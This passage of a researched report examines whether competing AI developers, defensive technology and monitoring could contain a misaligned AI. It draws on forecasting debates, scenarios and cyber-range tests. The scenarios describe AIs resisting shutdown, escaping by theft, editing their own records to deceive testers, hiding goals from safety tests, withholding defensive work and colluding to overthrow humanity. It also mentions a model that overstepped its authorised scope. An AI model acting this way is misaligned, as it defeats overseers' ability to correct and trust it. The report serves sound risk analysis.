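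Kokotajlo thinks countries would have to build armies too. He accepts that Buterin's measures might prevent a single decisive attack, but in his example, France cannot win a war just because its power grid resists hacking. It would have to beat a robot force built by the world's two largest economies.

Lukas Finnveden, a researcher in the same exchange, doubts that AI-equipped police could match a national army. He suggests that a government could buy AI for its armed forces from several companies, so that no single system commands every unit. Kokotajlo replied that the government in his scenario would refuse, because splitting the work would slow it down in the race with China and it already trusts OpenBrain's AIs. Finnveden himself worried that AIs from separate companies might all be misaligned. Whoever is right, Finnveden's proposal concerns how a government buys weapons, which goes well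 beyond registering developers.

### Who would build the defences

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected that Buterin had argued only against specific weapons, while a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method than any that people can imagine. That objection is hard to answer, but it is also hard to test, because it would apply equally to any defence. His more concrete objection is that AIs invent the defensive technology in the scenario, and all the best AIs belong to one coalition. They could fail to invent any defence that stood in their way, or produce a poor version of it. Demski thinks Buterin's hopes require a far more multipolar future than *AI 2027* describes, and perhaps a more multipolar one than is likely. Even hundreds of leading companies would train their AIs by similar methods on similar data, so the AIs might share the same flaws. Later tests give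 evidence on how similar different models' errors are.

Davidson doubted that an AI could hold back its work unnoticed. A worried company could ask both its AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defences. If the experts found a good idea that the AI had missed, the company would have reason to suspect the AI and could train it not to hold back. He admitted that the company in the scenario would probably not go to that trouble.

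Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Outsiders could list the ten best things OpenAI could do to avoid concentrating power in its own hands, and he thinks the company would quite possibly be doing none of them. Few people would take this as proof of bad intent, since a company can always point to other worthy projects. He expects employees to have the same difficulty showing bad intent in an AI that funds plenty of defensive research but neglects the few projects that matter. Finnveden thought the analogy depended on how much pressure there was. A handful of charities could not move OpenAI, but the American government and most of civil society together could, and a company united in distrusting its AI would be in a similarly strong position. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had been imagining a leadership that trusted the AI and a few junior employees who did not.

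The thread leaves some doubt about whether anyone would build defences early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI takeover, asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by chatbots, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared. One missing product is weak evidence, and markets do sometimes supply protection, such as spam filters and antivirus software. But those products mostly came after the harm, and Yudkowsky was asking about protection built beforehand.

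### Whether misaligned AIs would share the spoils

If several developers remain close rivals but all their AIs have goals that people would reject, Finnveden expects that the AIs would want to cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils, and that they would be able to. They would not have to be superintelligent. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated.

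One reader of the thread thought an AI might do better by siding with people. If three misaligned AIs could split the future equally, each would get a third, but people might offer one of them 80 per cent for defeating the other two. If that AI is sure of winning either way and sure that the other AIs would keep their word, the human offer is better when it puts the chance of people honouring it above 0.333/0.8, or about 42 per cent. If it gives the other AIs only an even chance of keeping their word, the threshold falls to about 21 per cent.

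The disagreement is therefore partly about whose promises an AI would believe. Davidson thinks people have the advantage because they can use courts and contracts that they intend to uphold, while AIs plotting a coup are already breaking the law and lying. He compares them with revolutionaries who turn on one another after they win. A single informer could expose the plot. And an AI that gains little from extra resources might accept a modest payment, which a few people could offer without everyone else's consent.

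Thane Ruthenis replied that ordinary people could neither enforce a bargain with a superintelligence nor check that it was keeping one, and that it would rig any tool it gave them for checking. Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would save them. He also suspects that at some level of AI ability people would be unable to tell which of two AIs accusing each other was telling the truth. He adds that the plotters would not have to trust one another if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. Davidson eventually accepted that superintelligent AIs would become good at making useful deals, while humanity might well not.

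Nobody in the exchange has evidence of how AIs with long-term plans would bargain, so the argument does not establish that they would collude. But it shows that the number of developers alone cannot settle the question, since ten companies with misaligned AIs might be more dangerous than two companies, one of which has an AI that will report the other's AI.

### A story in which the rivals stay close

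The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a more competitive market than the group's *AI 2027*. In this scenario, OpenBrain has two strong American rivals that trail it by only one month, and its misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down.

Agent-4 expects its makers to discover its true aims, so it uses its work on OpenBrain's security to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. It then joins forces with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. To make betrayal difficult, the two merge into one organisation of hundreds of thousands of copies of both. After a newspaper prints leaked evidence against Agent-4, the American government orders OpenBrain's AI and a competitor's, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has edited its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3,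 so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway, unaware of the copies in China. Agent-4 later puts its own trained parameters online and offers its help to governments that fear American dominance.

This story is awkward for both sides of the debate. As the optimist predicts, the rivals are closely matched and one of them notices the danger, but people cannot tell which AI to believe. The government's powers also fail, even though they go far beyond registration and already include staff inside the companies and a law that compels the companies to hand over models for testing.

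How persuasive the story is depends on how plausible the alliance is. *AI 2027 Response* calls the original scenario's alliance implausible because one party was much stronger than the other and the bargaining would be difficult. The newer story answers part of this objection by having the two AIs merge. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* describes the settlement as a treaty that lets Agent-4 use at most a quarter of the resources of space and DeepCent's AI at most half, leaving the rest to people.

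Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a scenario in which defensive technology stops the misaligned AIs, and predicted that Buterin would run into problems. The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* comes close to this. It presents a future built on defensive acceleration that runs to 2035, with input from Buterin. The institute offers it as a starting point for criticism, not a prediction.

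Detailed stories tend to seem more likely than they are. If a takeover needs ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, the takeover has about an 11 per cent chance. The same arithmetic applies to stories in which the defenders win. But a sceptic who shows that one step in a takeover story would fail has ruled out only that route, and, as Demski observed, a capable AI could look for another.

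### Defenders who must obey the law

Before this exchange, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that powerful good AGIs, systems with general abilities at or above the human level, would in many situations fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it act. He thinks better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient society would probably not be enough.

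The remedies that Byrnes thinks might work are extreme, and he considers all of them unlikely. One is to forcibly prevent everybody from building AGI. Another is to rely on a friendly AGI that people cannot correct or switch off. A third is to build a huge defence system after an AI disaster has persuaded people that they need one. An AGI that waits for permission before each move will be slow against an opponent that does not, but letting it act without permission is dangerous if its makers have got its goals slightly wrong. Byrnes wrote a month before ChatGPT appeared, and he reasoned about hypothetical systems without measurements.

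Barten and Martin (2025) explain in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that trust is partly a legal matter. A defensive AI that does what its owners want has to stay within the law, because the owners are liable for what it does. But a rogue AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, steal money and pay people to run errands. They note that Yann LeCun's "good AI" might therefore not be allowed to stop the bad one, and they describe five forms a lawful defender could take, each with its own limits.

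| Defender | What it may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | Few legal options on other people's servers |
| Police | Act against anyone who breaks the law | Has to wait for a crime, and only in its own country |
| Army | Act abroad under the law of war | Usually cannot act against its own citizens, and could start a war |
| Security service | Carry out secret operations at home or abroad | Discovery could cause a conflict |
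| Sovereign, an AI that runs or closely advises a state | Whatever the constitution permits | May need a democratic mandate, and everything depends on its being trustworthy |

Whether a defender may shut down an AI also depends on the AI's owner. A company that has lost control of its AI and wants help can give a defender permission to shut it down. If the company thinks its AI is harmless, or wants it to take over, only a public authority could intervene, and perhaps only after the AI has broken a law, which an AI that gained power entirely by persuasion might never do.

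The police could use a register at this point to find out whom to ask for permission. It would not give them the power to act if the owner refused, or to act against copies running in another country. Barten and Martin add that lawful defenders have their own advantages, including money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Legislators could also let defensive AIs do more, but looser rules might themselves be dangerous.

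### Whether one lost field can lose everything

Barten and Martin favour what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, which layers several imperfect protections so that each covers holes in the one before. If four independent layers each stop 80 per cent of attacks, only 0.16 per cent get through all four.

They then state what they call the single domain theorem: if attackers can win in one field where winning is sufficient for a takeover, the whole defence fails. This follows almost by definition, since a victory sufficient for a takeover leads to one whatever happens elsewhere. The theorem therefore does not show that AI takeover is likely. The dispute is over whether any such fields exist, and how many. If there were five, and defenders had an independent 95 per cent chance of holding each, they would hold all five only about 77 per cent of the time.

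Barten and Martin suspect that biology could be such a field. They rate it as strongly favouring attackers today, and cybersecurity as moderately favouring them. They think influence over individuals and physical defence could favour either side, depending on the circumstances. They call these ratings speculative, and Barten told a reader that AI helped write part of the text, so the ratings are best read as informed opinion.

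Buterin's argument about airborne disease implies that biology alone is not sufficient for takeover, because filters and early detection would leave survivors able to fight back. He may be right about takeover, but a failed attack could still kill a great many people. The theorem has a harsher counterpart for catastrophes short of takeover, which require only one badly defended field and don't require anyone to win.

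Barten and Martin illustrate their layers with an invented logistics AI, LogiCore-7, which passes its maker's safety tests while hiding a goal of extending its own control. One outside monitoring system detects odd encrypted traffic to warehouse machinery. Another, which tracks computing use across large AI deployments, finds that LogiCore-7 is using far more computing power on copies of itself than its declared purpose requires. A crisis centre then isolates its servers. Barten and Martin chose the outcome, so the example is not evidence that monitoring works, but it does show that they think defence requires someone to measure what the AI is doing and be able to disconnect it, as well as know what it is for.

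### What past conflicts can show

The optimists also draw evidence from the history of technology. Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2023 that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes, even when technology changes a lot. His main data series is the rate of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013, which swings widely from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend. The rate was about the same in 1640, when armies used swords and horses, as in 1940, when they used tanks and aircraft. He adds that computing became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, yet hackers did not take over the world, and that reading a human genome became about a million times cheaper without a visible increase in biological attacks. He suggests this may be because every attacker also has something to defend. An invader must hold what it has conquered, and a hacker needs secure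 computers.

The lawyer and AI policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe points out in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024) that the steadiness of war deaths over time is less reassuring than it looks, because deaths do not measure the balance between attack and defence. When defence is strong, wars may drag on and kill more people, as the First World War did. If attack and defence had stayed level, one might also expect territory to have stayed divided. Instead, four countries now hold about 30 per cent of the world's land, and O'Keefe is 99 per cent confident that the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago held far less than 1 per cent.

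Real shifts can also fail to show up in figures like these. In the Second World War, governments assembled teams of brilliant people to read each other's coded messages. Now anyone can download encryption that probably no government can break directly. That was a huge gain for defenders, and online shopping depends on it. But people put their money online only after they could protect it, so the share of wealth that thieves steal might look much the same before and after.

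The balance between attack and defence also depends on who is fighting whom, and over what. An essay by The Course Correct defines it as the cost of an attack divided by the cost of defeating it, so a high ratio favours the defender. Suppose country A must spend three times as much to attack B as B spends to defend itself, but B can attack A for a sixth of what A would spend to stop it. The product of the two ratios, 3 × 1/6, is 1/2, so both sides do better by attacking than by defending, even though B's own territory is well protected. The essay also describes a country that seals its borders against one enemy and so becomes a target for another, which had held back from using a disease as a weapon only because the infection might spread back to it. The author supports some defensive technology but criticises the belief that speeding it up will bring safety without diplomacy. Buterin's air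 filters seem safer than most measures in this respect, since they threaten nobody.

Nobody would be left to record a war that ended civilisation, so the absence of such a war from Tabarrok's series is also weak evidence against one. The most relevant part of the record is short, since nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years. Even if the risk of a nuclear war had been 3.7 per cent every year, there would have been roughly a one in twenty chance of getting through that period without one.

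O'Keefe's worry does not depend on a long-run trend towards attack, because a temporary advantage is enough if the winner can make its victory permanent. Stronger neighbours have conquered or destroyed many societies during such periods, and even if the balance later swung back, that did not help the losers. He also finds the worst wars getting worse, and counts several per century after 1600 that killed more than 100 people per 100,000, compared with none before. A reader offered another explanation, that wars have become more synchronised. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 per cent of the population but barely registered in the world total, whereas the wars of the twentieth century involved much of the world at once. If this explanation is right, weapons may matter less than the graph suggests.

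Wars between people may be a poor guide to an AI takeover. Human conquerors want to live in the places they conquer, and they have to fear their own weapons in enemy hands. An AI that no longer depended on people for power and repairs might not care about damage that harms only living things. Another reader suggested that the right comparison is what people have done to rainforests, buffalo and rats, which competed with them for space and mostly could not fight back. O'Keefe agreed that such comparisons fit better as AIs grow more powerful, but he thought military questions would still matter. For instance, an AI's ability to use nuclear weapons against people depends on whether people can keep control of the launch systems.

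The strongest defence of the historical argument is that defenders adapt to new threats. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares forecasts of disaster with predictions in the 2000s that declining oil supplies would wreck the economy. Those forecasters expected prices to rise but ignored the substitutes that high prices would encourage. Similarly, when accurate rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. Defenders can also afford to spend more on protection when more is at risk. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than the carriers it would save.

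One critic replied that this works only when an affordable countermeasure exists and the defender has time to find it. Foxes and rabbits keep each other in check over many generations in a large countryside with places to hide, but small populations in a sealed jar often die out. Defenders may not be able to catch up if the balance changes quickly. Armoured cars took years to design and buy, and the state survived each assassination in the meantime. History is therefore reassuring about AI to the extent that new means of attack arrive slowly and no early attack is fatal, but it is little guide to a change that happens within months.

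## How close rival developers are to one another

Rivals can stop a rogue AI only if their own systems are nearly as strong as it is. The contest model represents this gap as a lag, and researchers can estimate today's lag by comparing AI systems' test results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has made one such comparison.

### How Epoch AI scores the models

Different models take different tests, so averaging their scores would be misleading. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead estimates how hard each test is, much as a school could compare two exams using the marks of pupils who took both. According to Globaia, a website that charts global trends, Epoch does this for more than fifty tests and gives each model a single score. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two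 models' scores is meaningful. Older scores can shift by a few points because Epoch recalculates the index whenever it adds models or tests.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest since GPT-4's was OpenAI's o1's, which lasted just over three months.

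Those 17 changes include cases where a company beat its own model, as when OpenAI's o3-pro took the record from o3. Globaia counts 12 times that the lead passed from one company to another between March 2023 and November 2026. Leaving out GPT-4's long run, a company kept the lead for a little under three months on average.

The leads are also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which set a new record in March 2025, at 144.6. But its 90 per cent ranges overlap, at 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. Some of the 17 changes may be noise between models of equal ability. That would support the optimists, because models that nobody can rank with confidence are close rivals.

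The newest scores are less even. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a separate index, placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167 points that month, and by November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on Epoch AI's index, with 174. Seven points is about half a year of progress at the usual rate. Recalculation could account for part of the jump, and one model is too little evidence of a new trend. Still, a gap of this size would be unusually large for two leading companies.

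### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

Open-weight models matter to containment because defenders anywhere can run them without a developer's permission. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, compared with Epoch's October 2025 estimate of three months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

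At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, not four. Both figures can be right if closed models improved faster than their trend in early 2026, or in sudden jumps. A four-month lag would then mean a larger gap in ability than it would have a year earlier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the open-weight lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

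American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average over that period, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

These differences greatly change the result of the contest model. If a rival needs four weeks to prepare its defence, the leader has eleven weeks to attack when the rival is seven weeks behind, and about 34 weeks when it is seven months behind. A Chinese or open-weight rival would therefore offer little protection against an attack that takes three months. The protection the optimists describe would have to come from the few companies that trail by weeks.

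### How many companies are at the frontier

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Meta is a fourth close rival, since Artificial Analysis ranked it third among developers in September. Elon Musk's xAI might be a fifth, depending on how large a gap counts as close.

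Few companies control the computing power. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment that year, much of it for AI data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Two rival developers can therefore depend on the same supplier, which could slow both at once.

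Owning the most hardware in one place does not guarantee the best model. Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, yet xAI was not among the top three developers on Artificial Analysis' index. The size of a single site is an imperfect measure of a company's total computing power, since other companies spread theirs over many sites.

Computing power also determines how many copies of a model its owner can run. Globaia reports, from Anthropic's figures, that about 30,000 AI agents were running at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A hospital with paid access to the same model could not run nearly as many. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies use their models with something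 like 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders do. This is a loose guess, but even if it is ten times too high, a defender with an equally good model would be much weaker than the company that built it.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

Epoch and Artificial Analysis mostly compare models that outsiders can test, and developers have stronger models than these. In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A few weeks later OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, which The Next Web noted came from an unreleased model.

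Unreleased models can make the true lag between two companies longer or shorter than the lag between their released models, because both companies have them. A company's hidden margin is the time by which its best internal model is ahead of its best public one. The true lag is the lag between released models, plus the leader's hidden margin, minus the rival's. If the released models are seven weeks apart, the leader's margin is twelve weeks and the rival's is four, the true lag is 7 + 12 − 4 = 15 weeks. If the margins are swapped, the true lag is 7 + 4 − 12 = −1 week, so the apparent follower is a week ahead.

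Outsiders got their first detailed look at one such margin in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a report on its study inside Anthropic that covered several unreleased models. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October.

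The margin may be small. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as two public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. Model 4 scored higher, so three weeks is a low estimate of how far Anthropic's best internal model was ahead by the end of October. METR's study gives only Anthropic's margin, but the formula also needs its rivals' margins.

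Caution can widen the margin, because the models a developer considers too dangerous to sell are likely to be its most capable. Cotra suggests requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, and having an outside party check that they comply. But such a rule would have forced OpenAI to either sell GPT-6.1 Astra, a shelved model that overstepped its limits in testing, or stop using it.

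### Whether leads have begun to compound

The same lag is more dangerous when AI improves faster, as the comparison with doubling times showed. Cotra fears that if AI enormously speeds up AI research, a company a few months ahead might have a system that neither its rivals' AI nor ordinary institutions could resist. Whether the optimist's first assumption holds therefore depends partly on how much AI already contributes to building better AI.

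Anthropic publishes a measure of this contribution, the R&D Automation Index. The company divides the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rates how much of each its own AI, Claude, does. Claude "leads" a task when it takes a high-level request and does most of the work, and a person approves the result. The share that Claude leads was 1 per cent in March 2026, and over the next five months it was 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26 per cent. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

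Anthropic used Claude to produce the ratings, which is a weakness. Globaia reports that Claude's ratings exactly matched staff ratings 59 per cent of the time, while two employees rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 per cent of the time. The index is therefore at least as consistent as human judgement, though Claude and the staff could share a bias.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

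Neither milestone measures how much faster research goes, because the remaining human work can limit the overall speed. If Claude instantly did the 26 per cent of the work that it leads and the rest took as long as before, Anthropic's research would go 1/0.74 times as fast, or about 35 per cent faster. The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps with tasks that it does not lead.

Anthropic publicly estimated in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. The company was less certain in a private version of its report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's best guess in that version was slightly under two, though it conceded that the real figure might be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators there. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback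 loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. A loop is self-sustaining when each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next at least as quickly, without extra staff or chips.

METR's November findings suggest that Anthropic has been improving its models faster than it had claimed in public. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They plotted the scores of Anthropic's released and unreleased models on the company's own version of the Epoch index. The scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

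METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times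 as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. But he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

### What the speed-up means for rivals

METR's main figure compares Anthropic with its own past, so it does not show whether rivals are falling behind. When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic trailed in 2025 and part of its rapid rise was catching up. If so, its acceleration first brought the leading companies closer together. Another explanation is that other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests. In that case, rivals' scores overstate their ability, and Anthropic's lead is larger than the index suggests.

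A one-time jump could also produce much of the pattern. dprkay suspects that Anthropic made one large gain from its larger Mythos models and then improved at about 1.63 times the earlier pace. Writers at Scheme, cited by Globaia, agree that a single jump fits the scores as well as a loop that feeds itself. Rivals could match a jump by training larger models, but a loop that had started earlier at another company would be much harder to match.

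In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that such scores represent real research. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while actual work is messier. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in practice than extrapolations from benchmarks imply. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than those extrapolations predicted. His evidence includes little about Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied. METR accepts that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement.

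METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so nobody outside the company can settle how close its rivals are. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He called the material commercially sensitive and said that publishing it could give others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, Anthropic knows something its rivals do not, and part of its position depends on secrecy.

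Recent history partly supports the optimists. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by about 90 per cent in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, began to appear. A wider Epoch AI study found acceleration in three of four measures, apparently for the same reason. Yet OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first, led with o1 for only about three months before a competitor passed it. This shows that rivals can copy a new method quickly once its results are public, but they have much less to copy when a company keeps its best research model internal.

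### How a lead could grow

The gap between rival developers grows much more if only the leader speeds up than if all of them do. Suppose two companies each gain 15 points a year and one trails the other by seven weeks, or about 2 points. If both speed up to 29 points a year, the lag stays at seven weeks and the gap grows to about 4 points. If only the leader speeds up, after a year it is 16 points ahead. The lag is then about six and a half months, and the rival, still at its old pace, would need more than another year to reach the score the leader has at that point.

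The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, applied METR's estimate to its own forecasting model on 10 November. If the pace has doubled and 80 per cent of the gain is due to AI, then AI alone is speeding up progress about 1.7 times. If the present pace holds, progress in 2027 will equal about two years at the 2024–25 rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the model gives four to five years of progress. Three months earlier, the project's most bullish forecaster had given a pace this fast less than a 4 per cent chance. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

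The same forecasters think China could probably steal the recipe for an advanced model and follow within a few months. Theft would shorten the lag by giving another developer a system with the same flaws, which is a poor basis for containment.

No score shows how near any company is to a decisive advantage. Epoch's scale has no natural zero, so a 16-point lead does not translate into the multiples of capability that Millidge's formula uses. The measurements may also get less reliable as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

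Warnings can also arrive late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research by 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But it published the review in November, almost four months after that date, which is longer than companies have usually held the lead.

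## Tests of what AI systems can do in attack and in defence

The lag between developers shows how strong a rival AI is likely to be, but containment also depends on which systems an attacking AI can break and how well an equally capable AI can protect them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed tests of both attack and defence, often on models it receives before release.

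### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI measures hacking skill partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI can attack safely. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

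AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few to prove an improvement. A model with a constant 45 per cent chance of finishing would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-run tests, and six times or more in about another quarter. But the newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

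The results also depend on how much computing power a model can use. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on the two ranges and found that multiplying computing power by the same factor brought a similar gain each time, with no sign of levelling off. A defender with little computing power would therefore get less out of each copy of a model, and could also run fewer copies.

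Neither range had defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December. The range simulates a fictional research company's network, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity adviser, helped review its design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route that its designers deliberately left open. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

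The attacks were cheap and quick. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the newer model's median pace, an attack that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would succeed before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday. At the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, it would succeed before midnight.

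Conditions in Zero Energy still favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. Some built-in protections were off, the software lacked the latest security updates, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

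The tests may also understate what AI systems can do. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models had done original security research that AISI had not seen before.

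The optimist's second assumption is that rogue systems escalate slowly enough for people to respond. Zero Energy suggests that a team on duty around the clock would often have time to respond if it noticed the intruder. An organisation that leaves its alerts unread over the weekend would not have enough time.

### How fast hacking skill grows

To estimate the speed of progress, AISI gives models a large set of separate hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. The first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either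 trend predicted.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with the help of ten professional security experts and independently found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Both estimates are uncertain. AISI's set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI relies mostly on experts' guesses of how long these would take. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so the trend does not depend on one model's result. But Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the set can no longer measure the strongest models. AISI also limits how much text each model may process per task, so its results understate what the models could do with a higher limit.

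*The AI Security Landscape*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models continue a long-term trend rather than mark a sudden jump. It cites a largely correct forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a coding test would rise from about 60 to 87 per cent within a year. But coding is a different skill from attacking a network, and AISI's wrong prediction about Zero Energy shows that even specialists can misjudge the pace. Even steady growth can leave defenders behind. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a defender with a five-month-old model can handle tasks only about half as long as the newest model can.

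### Attacks nobody asked for

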